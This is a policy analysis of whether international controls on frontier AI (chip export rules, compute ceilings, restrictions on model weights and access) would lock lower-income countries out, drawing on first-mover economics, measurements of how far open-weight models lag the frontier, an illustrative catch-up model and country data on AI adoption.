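# Would international controls on AI lock lower-income countries out? Catch-up, access and who writes the rules

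## The question, the countries and the controls

In September 2026 Pakistan's foreign minister told the United Nations Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Some of these calls came from the industry. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had asked developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea but did not help sketch the details. All four lead companies that already build such models. A country that has none may reasonably wonder how a slowdown would affect its chances of building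 them.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one, so any rule about the frontier has to settle whether its limit changes too. International AI controls are rules that limit who may build, hold or use frontier AI across borders. The usual argument for them is that frontier AI is dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, warns that if advanced capabilities spread to reckless or hostile actors, the result could be artificial pandemics or major cyberattacks. The same passage also raises the concern that their spread to foreign adversaries could weaken the lead of American companies. This mix of safety and commercial reasons feeds the suspicion in poorer countries that limits on AI would mainly protect those who reached the frontier first.

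### From chips to everyday use

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Very few firms supply it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty scientists with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, found several steps in the supply chain where a single company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs the ones used for AI. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, 75% was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. That 10% covers Europe, Japan and the Gulf states as well as every poorer country except China.

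Training turns compute and data into a model. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a network of simple processing units, and the training program adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Those strengths are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks and needs less compute but a lot of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

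Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and the developer decides who gets it. Most leading American companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The difference matters a good deal to a government that depends on foreign suppliers. The Panel points out that the producer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access and that sensitive data can stay in the country. The producer also cannot see misuse or stop it.

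Developers can also narrow the gap through distillation, in which they train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it can spread advanced abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are secret.

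The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divides the path from a finished model to its effects on people's lives into access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Access determines who could use a model, but creates no economic value by itself. Adoption is the slow stage, in which a hospital or firm fits the model into its work. This requires skills, usable data and some willingness to reorganise. Diffusion is the spread of that use across firms, sectors and countries.

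A rule can bite at several places along this path.

- **Chips.** An export control is a law that requires a government licence before goods, software or know-how go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds a global register of compute, identity checks on buyers and checks on where chips are after their sale.
- **Training.** The same proposal would build ceilings on computation into the hardware, so that an unauthorised training run becomes impossible or prohibitively hard.
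- **Weights.** A government can forbid a developer to publish or export the file. Such a rule has to come early, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.
- **Access.** A government can order a company to shut out certain customers, as the United States did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend two models for non-US persons, an event that NewsTimes' *No longer a fable not a myth either* (2026) described for Nigerian readers.

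Where a control applies determines whom it affects. A ceiling on training affects only organisations that could afford a very large training run, and few lower-income countries have such an organisation. An access order also affects firms that never planned to train a model, such as a software company in Lagos. Chip controls fall between the two, because running a model for many users also takes chips.

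### Which countries

"Lower-income countries" here means the World Bank's low-income and middle-income groups. The Bank sorts economies each July by gross national income per person. For the year to June 2027, Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the ceilings as $1,175 for low income, $4,635 for lower-middle income and $14,375 for upper-middle income. Roughly 130 of the 218 economies listed fall below the upper-middle-income ceiling. The labels help decide who can get cheap loans and development aid. They can also change for odd reasons. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per person, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

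China is an upper-middle-income country, but it has the second-largest stock of AI compute. Its institutions produced 35 notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 13 from all other countries combined. Averaging China with countries such as Malawi would make any finding meaningless, so this report always presents China separately.

Even without China, the group is very mixed. India and Kenya are both lower-middle-income countries on the World Bank's list, yet controls would affect them differently. Okolo and Raji (2026) note in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that India is building significant AI capabilities of its own, and India's foreign minister told the UN that each nation has a right to develop its own models. A limit on training could one day bind an Indian laboratory. Kenya has a national AI strategy and a bill on robotics and AI before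 its parliament, and *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) counts it as the only African member of the international network of government AI safety institutes. But all of Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. In the near term, Kenya's stake is whether its firms and ministries can rent, download and adapt models that others have made.

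The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a low-income country and also one of the least developed countries, a separate UN category that takes account of health, education and economic vulnerability as well as income. Okolo and Raji report that 27% of people in low-income countries have access to the internet. Most Congolese need electricity and a connection before access to frontier models can matter to them. The Congolese prime minister linked AI infrastructure to the country's cobalt when she spoke at the UN. The country supplies this raw material for hardware but has very little role in the later stages of the supply chain.

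Other labels cover different sets of countries. Okolo and Raji use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as minorities. Barbados is a prominent voice for the Global South on AI, but the World Bank classes it as high-income. Ukraine is middle-income, but hardly anyone would place it in the Global South.

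### Who imposes the control

A single state can impose controls on its own, as the United States has done with chips for years. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* describes American limits on exports of advanced chips and software that mainly targeted China but can affect developing countries around the world. The June 2026 order applied the same legal tool to finished models. By July 2026 there were reports that Beijing was also considering tighter limits on exports of its most advanced models. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, took this as a sign that China was choosing to guard its technology.

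A club of states can act together and exclude the rest. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, from the research centre GovAI, explains why such clubs appeal to their members: small groups of similar countries agree faster, and if only a few countries produce the leading technology, only those few need to coordinate to remove most of the risk. GovAI thinks this reasoning undervalues the other countries, because capabilities spread.

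A universal agreement would be open to every state and aim to bind them all. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for wide participation may be effectiveness, since bad actors can move to places the rules don't cover. Researchers have drawn freely on nuclear history for templates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares purely national regulation, a partnership of American allies, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No universal agreement exists yet. All 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, but it commits them to cooperate and does not limit anyone's AI models. Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention in September 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports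 that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General was still urging states to develop a framework within a year.

Nearly all the controls now in force were imposed by one state or a limited group of states. When the United States blocks a chip sale to a foreign buyer, American buyers can still get the chip. A universal agreement might also restrict the leading countries' own laboratories, or it might lock in their lead through a treaty that would be much harder to undo than a licensing rule. Export controls provide only indirect evidence about which would happen. The rest of the evidence has to come from draft treaties and from how older agreements handled other technologies.

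### The argument in four premises

Critics of controls often state their fear in a phrase. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on weapons controls and AI, says that for the Global South, "safety" defined by the leading states amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". Behind the phrase lies an argument with several steps:

1. Without controls, lower-income countries would narrow the gap with the leaders.
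2. What controls withhold matters to those countries' development.
3. Controls fall harder on latecomers than on leaders.
4. The leaders write the rules and will not compensate the rest.

Therefore, international AI controls entrench first-mover advantage.

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that a country or company has because it arrived early, beyond what its skill or resources would give a later entrant. A control entrenches that advantage if it makes the gap larger or longer-lasting than it would otherwise have been. A wide gap therefore doesn't prove entrenchment, because it might have been as wide without the control. The four premises must also all be true of the same country and the same control. For example, evidence that India could catch up in building models can't be combined with evidence that an access order would hurt clinics in Malawi.

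Catching up (premise 1) can mean building AI, using it or closing the gap in income, and the premise needs one of these to be under way or likely. Falling costs are the natural support for it. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, observes that once someone has demonstrated a frontier capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. But for the gap to narrow, followers have to gain ground faster than the frontier advances, and the cheaper technology has to reach countries that are short of power, skills and money. The argument could also work with a weaker premise. If the gap were going to widen anyway, a control that widened it further would still do harm, but defenders of the argument could no longer say that the control had stopped a catch-up.

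Whether the withheld thing matters (premise 2) depends on the substitutes. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel named three routes to AI capacity in November 2026. A country can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. The premise holds only if the routes left open by a control are clearly worse for some important use, in medicine, farming or public administration. The control must also be what prevents that use. A ministry with no usable data and no staff to run the system loses little from a ban on the best model until it has both.

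The claim about unequal burden (premise 3) is a comparison, so it requires showing that controls hurt latecomers more than leaders. Timing could make the burden unequal, because leaders keep the models and chips they already have while the rule stops others from reaching the same point. Fixed costs could also do so, since a licence application or an audit that is a nuisance to a giant company can put a small one out of business. *The LLM Mirage* argues that compute thresholds become a barrier to entry and push countries into renting foreign software and infrastructure. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues more broadly that standards reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote them, and everybody else pays to adapt. However, a ceiling might stop the leaders and give the others time to approach it, and premise 3 holds only if that effect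 is smaller than the added burden on latecomers.

Premise 4 combines a claim about power with a prediction about compensation. On power, the Panel cites a UN trade and development count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. For the claim to hold, the rules would also have to be worse for those countries than rules they had helped to write. The prediction concerns benefit sharing, the deliberate transfer of AI resources, access or proceeds to countries that would not otherwise get them. Participants at a UN-backed summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed one version, shared regional pools of AI chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power. The prediction is right only if such transfers fail to arrive, are too small to make up for what the controls take away, or come on terms that let the giver withdraw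 them at will.

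## What first-mover advantage means and when it becomes entrenched

The argument's conclusion is that international AI controls entrench first-mover advantage. The phrase comes from business strategy, where *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) applies it to firms that enter a new market early. The encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (Lieberman, 2010) warns that a pioneer may do well because of the same skills that allowed it to go first. Similarly, the United States is ahead in AI, but it may owe that position to capital, universities or chips that it would still have had if it had started two years later.

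Cirik and Makadok (2023), in *First-Mover Advantages Versus First-Mover Benefits*, use two comparisons to separate the effect of timing from the effect of a firm's strength. The first compares the pioneer with its follower, which gives the observed advantage, and the second compares the pioneer with how it would have done if it had entered second, which isolates the effect of timing. In an invented example, a pioneer earns 100 and its follower 60, but the pioneer would have earned 85 if it had entered second. The observed advantage is 40, of which 15 comes from moving first and 25 from being the stronger firm. Nobody can observe the 85, so the split is always an estimate.

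A firm can have market power, the ability to keep prices above cost or keep rivals out, without having been early. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* counts Google, Microsoft and Facebook among the followers. Many pioneers never gain market power. Lieberman and Montgomery discuss a study of 36 product categories, which found that 47% of pioneers failed, compared with 8% of the firms that became early market leaders.

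Entrenchment is separate from all of these. It depends on how the gap would have developed without a rule. A rule can entrench a lead that has little to do with having been first. If the American lead comes mostly from capital and chips, a control could still prolong it, but repealing the control would not end the lead.

Moving first seems to help firms gain market share. Among American money market funds, Lieberman and Montgomery report average shares of 29.2% for first movers, 19.2% for second movers and 5.7% for third movers. The evidence on profits is less encouraging. In one large dataset, pioneers were more profitable for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 1997 analysis that found no advantage once it left out market share and several other questionable design choices. In 2026 Lieberman concluded that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".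 These results concern firms, and countries do not go bankrupt and vanish from the sample, so we can infer little about national AI industries from the failure rates, though the mechanisms behind the results carry over better.

### The case for coming late

Economic historians have also argued that latecomers can do well. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, agreed with Marx that less developed countries broadly follow the path of advanced ones, as Germany had followed England. But he thought that latecomers industrialised differently. They could borrow technology that others had paid to develop. They built on a large scale from the start, and relied on banks or the state to direct capital to industry. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, observes that few serious courses in political economy leave this model out.

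Gerschenkron's advantage is only potential, because a country has to raise money and train people to use it, and those in power may not want to. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models political elites who block new technology because they could lose their position if it spread. They do this when political competition is limited and their power is under threat. A country can therefore stay behind for domestic reasons, and a fair test of entrenchment should not count that part of the gap as an effect of foreign controls.

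### What could make an AI lead last

Lieberman and Montgomery advise being suspicious of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name a mechanism. They recognise four: technology the pioneer can keep to itself, scarce assets it can acquire early, switching costs for customers, and network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The AI industry has some version of most of these.

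Training is a fixed cost that a developer has to pay before it earns anything from customers, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little. If training cost $500 million, for example, a developer with 100 million users would have to recover $5 from each, and a rival with one million users would have to recover $500 from each. This advantage comes from size, so being early helps only if it brings in customers first and they stay.

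Revenue from one generation of a product can then pay for the next. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of Samsung, which led through several generations of memory chips. It earned high profits early in each generation, when it had few competitors, and invested them in the next. An AI company can do the same by charging a premium for the best model and spending the proceeds on compute. Followers have less to spend. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, puts the 2025 revenue of Z.ai, a Beijing developer of open-weight models, at $105 million, which is less than a leading system costs to build. Investors have made up some of the difference. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. A laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka would probably find it much harder to raise that kind of money.

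User data could matter more in future. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and the reactions of live users can serve as the reward. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on this feedback. A developer that gives away its model's weights sees much less of what users do with them.

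Talent and chips are scarce, and an early leader can hire the best researchers and book chip factories' output in advance. Lieberman doubts that securing scarce resources gives a large advantage in practice. Researchers also change jobs and take what they know with them, so the leader's hires can later help rivals catch up.

Standards and switching costs can entrench a first mover by making it expensive for customers to leave. A ministry that has trained its staff on one company's assistant and built its software around that company's API has to pay to switch. Ünekbas, in *Do First-Mover Advantages Last?*, lists lock-in, network effects and data feedback loops among the usual reasons for regulating digital platforms. But business customers of AI seem willing to switch. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong says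 use of open-weight models surged in a single quarter because the flagship models were "too expensive". The switching costs for that kind of routine work cannot have been very high.

AI that speeds up AI research is the mechanism with the least precedent. A developer can use its best model to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods before anyone outside has access to that model. Its lead then helps it get further ahead. The size of this effect depends on how much better the leader's model is at AI research than the models its followers can use. If followers can download a model only a few months older, they get much of the same help.

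### What wears a lead away

Followers save money because they know what works. Lieberman and Montgomery cite studies from the 1980s in which imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and did so within four years in 60% of cases. Across 46 major product innovations, the average time before the first competitor appeared also fell, from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced from 1967 to 1986.

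In AI the saving can be much larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's measurements, includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August on Epoch's capability index. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about one-eleventh as much training compute, though this ratio is rough because Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

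Better hardware and algorithms explain only part of this saving. Followers can also learn from published research which methods are worth trying, and distillation lets them avoid working everything out again. When a model's weights are released openly, a third developer can start from the finished model.

A change of technology can also erase an early lead. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of European mobile operators in which the 2G pioneers lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived. Pioneers generally do best where markets and technology change slowly, which does not sound like AI. But a leader can keep its position across generations of technology, as Samsung did in memory chips by using the profits from each generation to pay for the next. It is still unclear whether AI will be more like memory chips or mobile networks.

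Followers have not overtaken the leaders so far. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Copying works well for reaching a point that someone else has already reached.

### How far behind the followers are

Comparisons of open-weight and closed models give the best public measure of how fast followers catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.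 Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is wider.

Other measures give somewhat different results. Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

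The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had earlier measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap widened again.

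The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have already seen. The three-month figure may therefore understate the lag. Even so, the lag has persisted, and all of these estimates put it at under a year.

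These followers are mostly Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard guest lecture, gives a timeline of the key open-weight models since 2023. Every 2026 entry comes from China, and every earlier entry comes from China, the United States or France. In April, the Chinese companies Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek held the top three places in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

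China fits Gerschenkron's pattern quite well. Interconnects attributes the success of Kimi K3 in July 2026 to good execution on known methods, data and tools. The measured lag is evidence that Chinese companies can catch up in building AI, but not that anyone in Kenya or Bangladesh is doing so, although people there can download the resulting models.

### An illustrative model of catching up

A small model helps to show how different controls would act on such a gap. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. Suppose that the leader's capability rises by g units a month and that the follower closes a share k of the gap each month. The gap then changes at this rate:

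change in gap per month = g − (k × gap)

The gap stops changing when k × gap equals g, so it settles at g/k. With g = 1 and k = 1/6, it settles at 6 units. At that distance the follower gains 6 × 1/6 = 1 unit a month, the same as the leader. The leader takes six months to gain 6 units, so the follower stays six months behind, even if it keeps learning this quickly for years.

Now let one of four rules take effect while the gap is at 6. The table treats the follower's progress as continuous.

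| Rule | What it changes | Gap after 6 months | Gap in the long run | Long-run position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 months behind |
| Denial | k falls from 1/6 to 1/12 | 8.4 | 12 | 12 months behind |
| Common ceiling | The leader stops and the follower may rise to the same level | 2.2 | 0 | Level with the leader |
| Freeze | Both stop where they are | 6 | 6 | Never reaches the leader's level |
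| Slowdown | g falls from 1 to 1/2 | 4.1 | 3 | 6 months behind |

Denial means withholding something the follower learns from or builds with, such as chips, weights or access to the best models. It entrenches the leader's advantage in the plain sense, because the follower's progress at first drops to half its former speed and the gap widens until it has doubled.

A common ceiling has the opposite effect. The leader has to wait while the follower keeps closing the capability gap, and after six months only about 37% of it is left. Raschka's measure, the lag in time, would still rise from 6 months to 8.2, because the follower would then be at a level the leader had reached 8.2 months earlier. A longer lag in months is therefore not a sign of entrenchment under a ceiling.

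In the table, the follower is 6 units behind with or without the freeze. But the freeze stops it from ever reaching the leader's present level, which it would otherwise have reached within six months. That is a large loss for a country that cares about what its models can do, and not only about its rank. A freeze also entrenches the gap in the strict sense if the follower was about to speed up, for instance because it had just built its first large data centre.

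A slowdown that halves the leader's speed also halves a follower country's gap in capability, but the country stays six months behind. The time lag is the capability gap divided by the leader's speed, which equals 1/k, so it depends only on k, the rate at which the follower learns.

Any of these rules could be called an international limit on frontier AI, but their effects on the gap range from doubling it to closing it. Who gains and who loses therefore depends on the form of the control. In this model, premise 3, that controls fall harder on latecomers, is true of denial but not of a common ceiling. Real proposals may combine several forms. Suppose a treaty stopped the leader at a ceiling but enforced it with chip controls that halved k. The gap would still close, but more slowly, with about 61% of it remaining after six months, compared with 37% under the ceiling alone.

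### What the model omits

k is fixed in the model, but in practice it partly depends on what the leaders choose to do. If they stopped publishing research, or found a way to prevent distillation, k would fall without any government acting. A slowdown could also backfire if the leaders used the time to guard their methods more closely.

It also leaves out the possibility that a lead helps the leader pull further ahead, through reinvested revenue or AI that does AI research. Suppose this adds a × gap to the leader's monthly gain. The gap then settles at g/(k − a). With k at 1/6 and a at 1/12, that is 12 units instead of 6, the same result as under denial but with no control in place. If a reaches 1/6, the gap keeps growing. Defenders of a ceiling could make a strong argument from this case, because waiting would make catch-up steadily harder. Nobody has a good measurement of a, and the lags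 so far do not suggest that it has exceeded k.

Models also don't gain the same amount of capability each month. Mozilla's figures imply that the best closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. If that ratio held, open models would manage tasks of about 7 hours when closed models managed 12, and about 28 hours when closed models managed 48. The lag in months would be the same, but the difference in task length would have grown from 5 hours to 20. Whether that counts as a wider gap depends on how much the extra hours matter to the people using the models.

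The model also leaves out compliance. A leader could keep improving a private AI system under a ceiling, and it would still have its chips, staff and customers when the ceiling was lifted. Nor does the model cover whether a rule prevents an accident or delays a useful medicine, and those effects could easily matter more to a poor country than the size of the gap.

Most lower-income countries are not followers in the model's sense, because nobody there is building anything close to a frontier model. Their k is roughly zero, so denial cannot lower it, and the gap in building AI grows by g every month. A ceiling or a freeze would stop the gap from growing but would not give these countries the money, power or engineers to start closing it. The gap in using AI has its own k, which depends on electricity, skills and prices as well as on controls.

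## How AI is spreading to lower-income countries

The first premise is that lower-income countries would narrow the gap without controls. For most of them, this is the gap in AI use or income. AI assistants have been on sale to the public for only about four years, but economists have two centuries of data on how earlier technologies spread.

### Late arrival and light use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) distinguishes between adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and intensity of use, how much of the technology people then use, such as the number of telephones or tractors per person. Over two centuries, adoption lags in poor countries converged with those in rich ones, while intensity of use in poor countries fell further behind.

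A simple formula shows why the distinction matters:

use = m × s(t − L)

Here t is the number of years since the invention, L is the adoption lag, and m is the long-run level of use. The curve s climbs from 0 to 1 in the years after the technology arrives. A country with a long lag eventually catches up if its m is high, but one with a short lag and a low m gets the technology almost at once and never uses it as much as other countries do.

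A hypothetical example shows how a low m affects income. Suppose a technology raises output by 20% wherever people use it. A country that uses it in 90% of its economy gains 18%, while one that uses it in 30% gains 6%. The ratio of the first country's income to the second's rises by about 11%. After five such technologies, the ratio is about 71% higher, even if all five arrived in both countries on the same day.

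Comin and Mestieri find that lags in adopting technology account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, and that differences in how intensively countries used technology account for the divergence during the twentieth. In an earlier working paper, they estimate that these two patterns explain 80% of the divergence since 1820. That estimate comes from a model of adoption and growth, and the true share may be lower if some of the causation runs from income to technology, because rich countries can afford more of it.

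This history includes some export controls, so it can't show exactly what happens without them. Britain, for example, banned the export of much textile machinery until 1843. But the gap in use grew mainly in the twentieth century, when anyone who could pay could buy most everyday technologies. If AI follows the same pattern, it will reach poor countries quickly and the gap in use will still grow.

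World Bank economists found in 2024 that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, had reached almost every economy within 16 months of ChatGPT's release. Middle-income countries accounted for about half of the traffic to these tools. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, though they have roughly a twelfth of the world's population.

### What Microsoft's figures show

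Microsoft has the broadest country data on AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies. The method scales up anonymised usage data from Microsoft's own products to account for the devices and phones that those products miss.

The figures up to March 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter from a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. Microsoft sorts countries into a Global North and a Global South, categories that do not match the World Bank's income groups.

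| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the ratio between the two shares has hardly changed. Microsoft says that adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true for the first quarter of 2026 if growth is measured in percentage points rather than proportionally.

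Whether this counts as falling behind depends on where use eventually settles. If both groups are heading for 80% and the South is simply later, the gap in points would widen for a few years and then close as the North ran out of new users. The early years could look much the same if the South were instead going to level off at 45%, so about a year of data is not enough to show which is happening. Premise 1 holds only if the South is simply later.

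The averages imply that about four-fifths of the world's working-age people, and about two-thirds of its AI users, live in the South. Adoption varies widely within the group. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the news site IT-Online, while Thailand was at 12.4%. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts some of the least developed countries, in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, below 10%.

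Some poorer countries are catching up in AI use in proportional terms. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 31% in Laos and by about 25% in Vietnam, Cambodia, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, while the North's average rose by 20%. Because these countries started from low levels, the gap in percentage points may still have grown.

The estimates have serious weaknesses. Microsoft sees most of its users on computers, but most people in poor countries go online by phone, so the figures for those countries depend more on the scaling than on observed use. The scaling also takes account of internet access, so some of the correlation between AI use and internet access comes from the method itself. If a family of five shares one phone, Microsoft's data may show one user. People who hide their location with a virtual private network can be counted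 in the wrong country. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also warns of thin coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

The measure also gives a student who asked one question the same weight as a programmer who works with AI all day. It counts users but leaves out how much each one uses AI, which is a large part of what Comin and Mestieri mean by intensity.

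### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's figures for its assistant, Claude, come closer to measuring how heavily each country uses AI. Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude.ai use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the country uses Claude as much as its working-age population would predict. Dataconomy's *Anthropic Economic Index reveals uneven Claude AI adoption* (2025) gives scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.20 for Nigeria. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria.

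That difference is far larger than Microsoft's ratio of less than two to one, partly because it compares two individual countries at opposite ends of the range. But heavy users also count for more in Anthropic's index. If other assistants show a similar pattern, the gap in how much people use AI is wider than the gap in how many people use it.

Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, quotes Anthropic's later estimate that 1% more GDP per person goes with 0.7% more Claude use per person. If that estimate holds, a country with twenty times another's income per person would use Claude about eight times as much per person, which is very unequal, though less so than income. Strauss uses Anthropic's own data to argue that the relationship fails among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If that is right, a middle-income country's AI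 use depends on more than its income, and factors such as language, schooling and the mix of industries may give it some room to move ahead of richer neighbours.

Countries also differ in how they use AI. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India and about a third worldwide, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index*. People in low-adoption countries were also more likely to hand over a whole task, while those in high-adoption countries more often worked back and forth with the model. Claude use in India seems concentrated in the software industry and has yet to spread far into other work. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds a broader mix of tasks worldwide by February 2026, including more lower-wage ones, so use in India may broaden too.

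Claude is one product and is popular with programmers, so its usage data are a poor guide to how teachers or shopkeepers use AI. ChatGPT has a much broader range of users. OpenAI's September 2025 study of them found higher growth rates in lower-income countries than in richer ones. This is the best evidence for premise 1 in the company data, but it requires the same caution as the figures for Laos. If use doubles from 2% to 4% in one country while rising from 30% to 36% in another, the gap between them still widens from 28 to 32 percentage points.

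All the company figures probably miss some use in poorer countries. Anthropic's and OpenAI's data won't include a clinic that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computer, or a person who uses a Chinese app on a cheap phone. Nobody knows how much use is missed in total.

### What holds use back

Many people in poorer countries still lack the basics for using AI. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, 98.1% of people in the North and 88.9% in the South have electricity, 90.1% and 65.7% have internet access, and 70.1% and 48.2% have basic digital skills. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people, about half the world, lack at least one of these. Low-income countries are much worse off than the southern average. Okolo and Raji's figure for internet access there was 27%.

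A connection may also be too slow or too expensive to use much. Someone who buys mobile data in small prepaid amounts can afford to send a few text questions, but a long voice conversation or a batch of photographs of diseased maize uses far more data. A cheap phone with a small screen is fine for asking questions, but it is very awkward for writing software or checking a spreadsheet, which are among the uses most likely to raise someone's income.

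Language is a separate obstacle. Microsoft finds that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. Models learn from text, and much less of it exists in Chichewa than in English. Processing the same sentence can also cost more in these languages, because developers who build on an API usually pay by the token, a fragment of a word, and models tend to split rarer languages into more tokens.

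The language barrier has been falling, however. Microsoft links the recent growth in AI use in Asia partly to models' better performance in local languages. On one standard test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while its successor GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. Use in South Korea surged in late 2025 after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Japan and South Korea are rich and well connected, so little besides language was holding back use there. In Malawi, a model that was better in Chichewa would help only people who have a phone and a signal.

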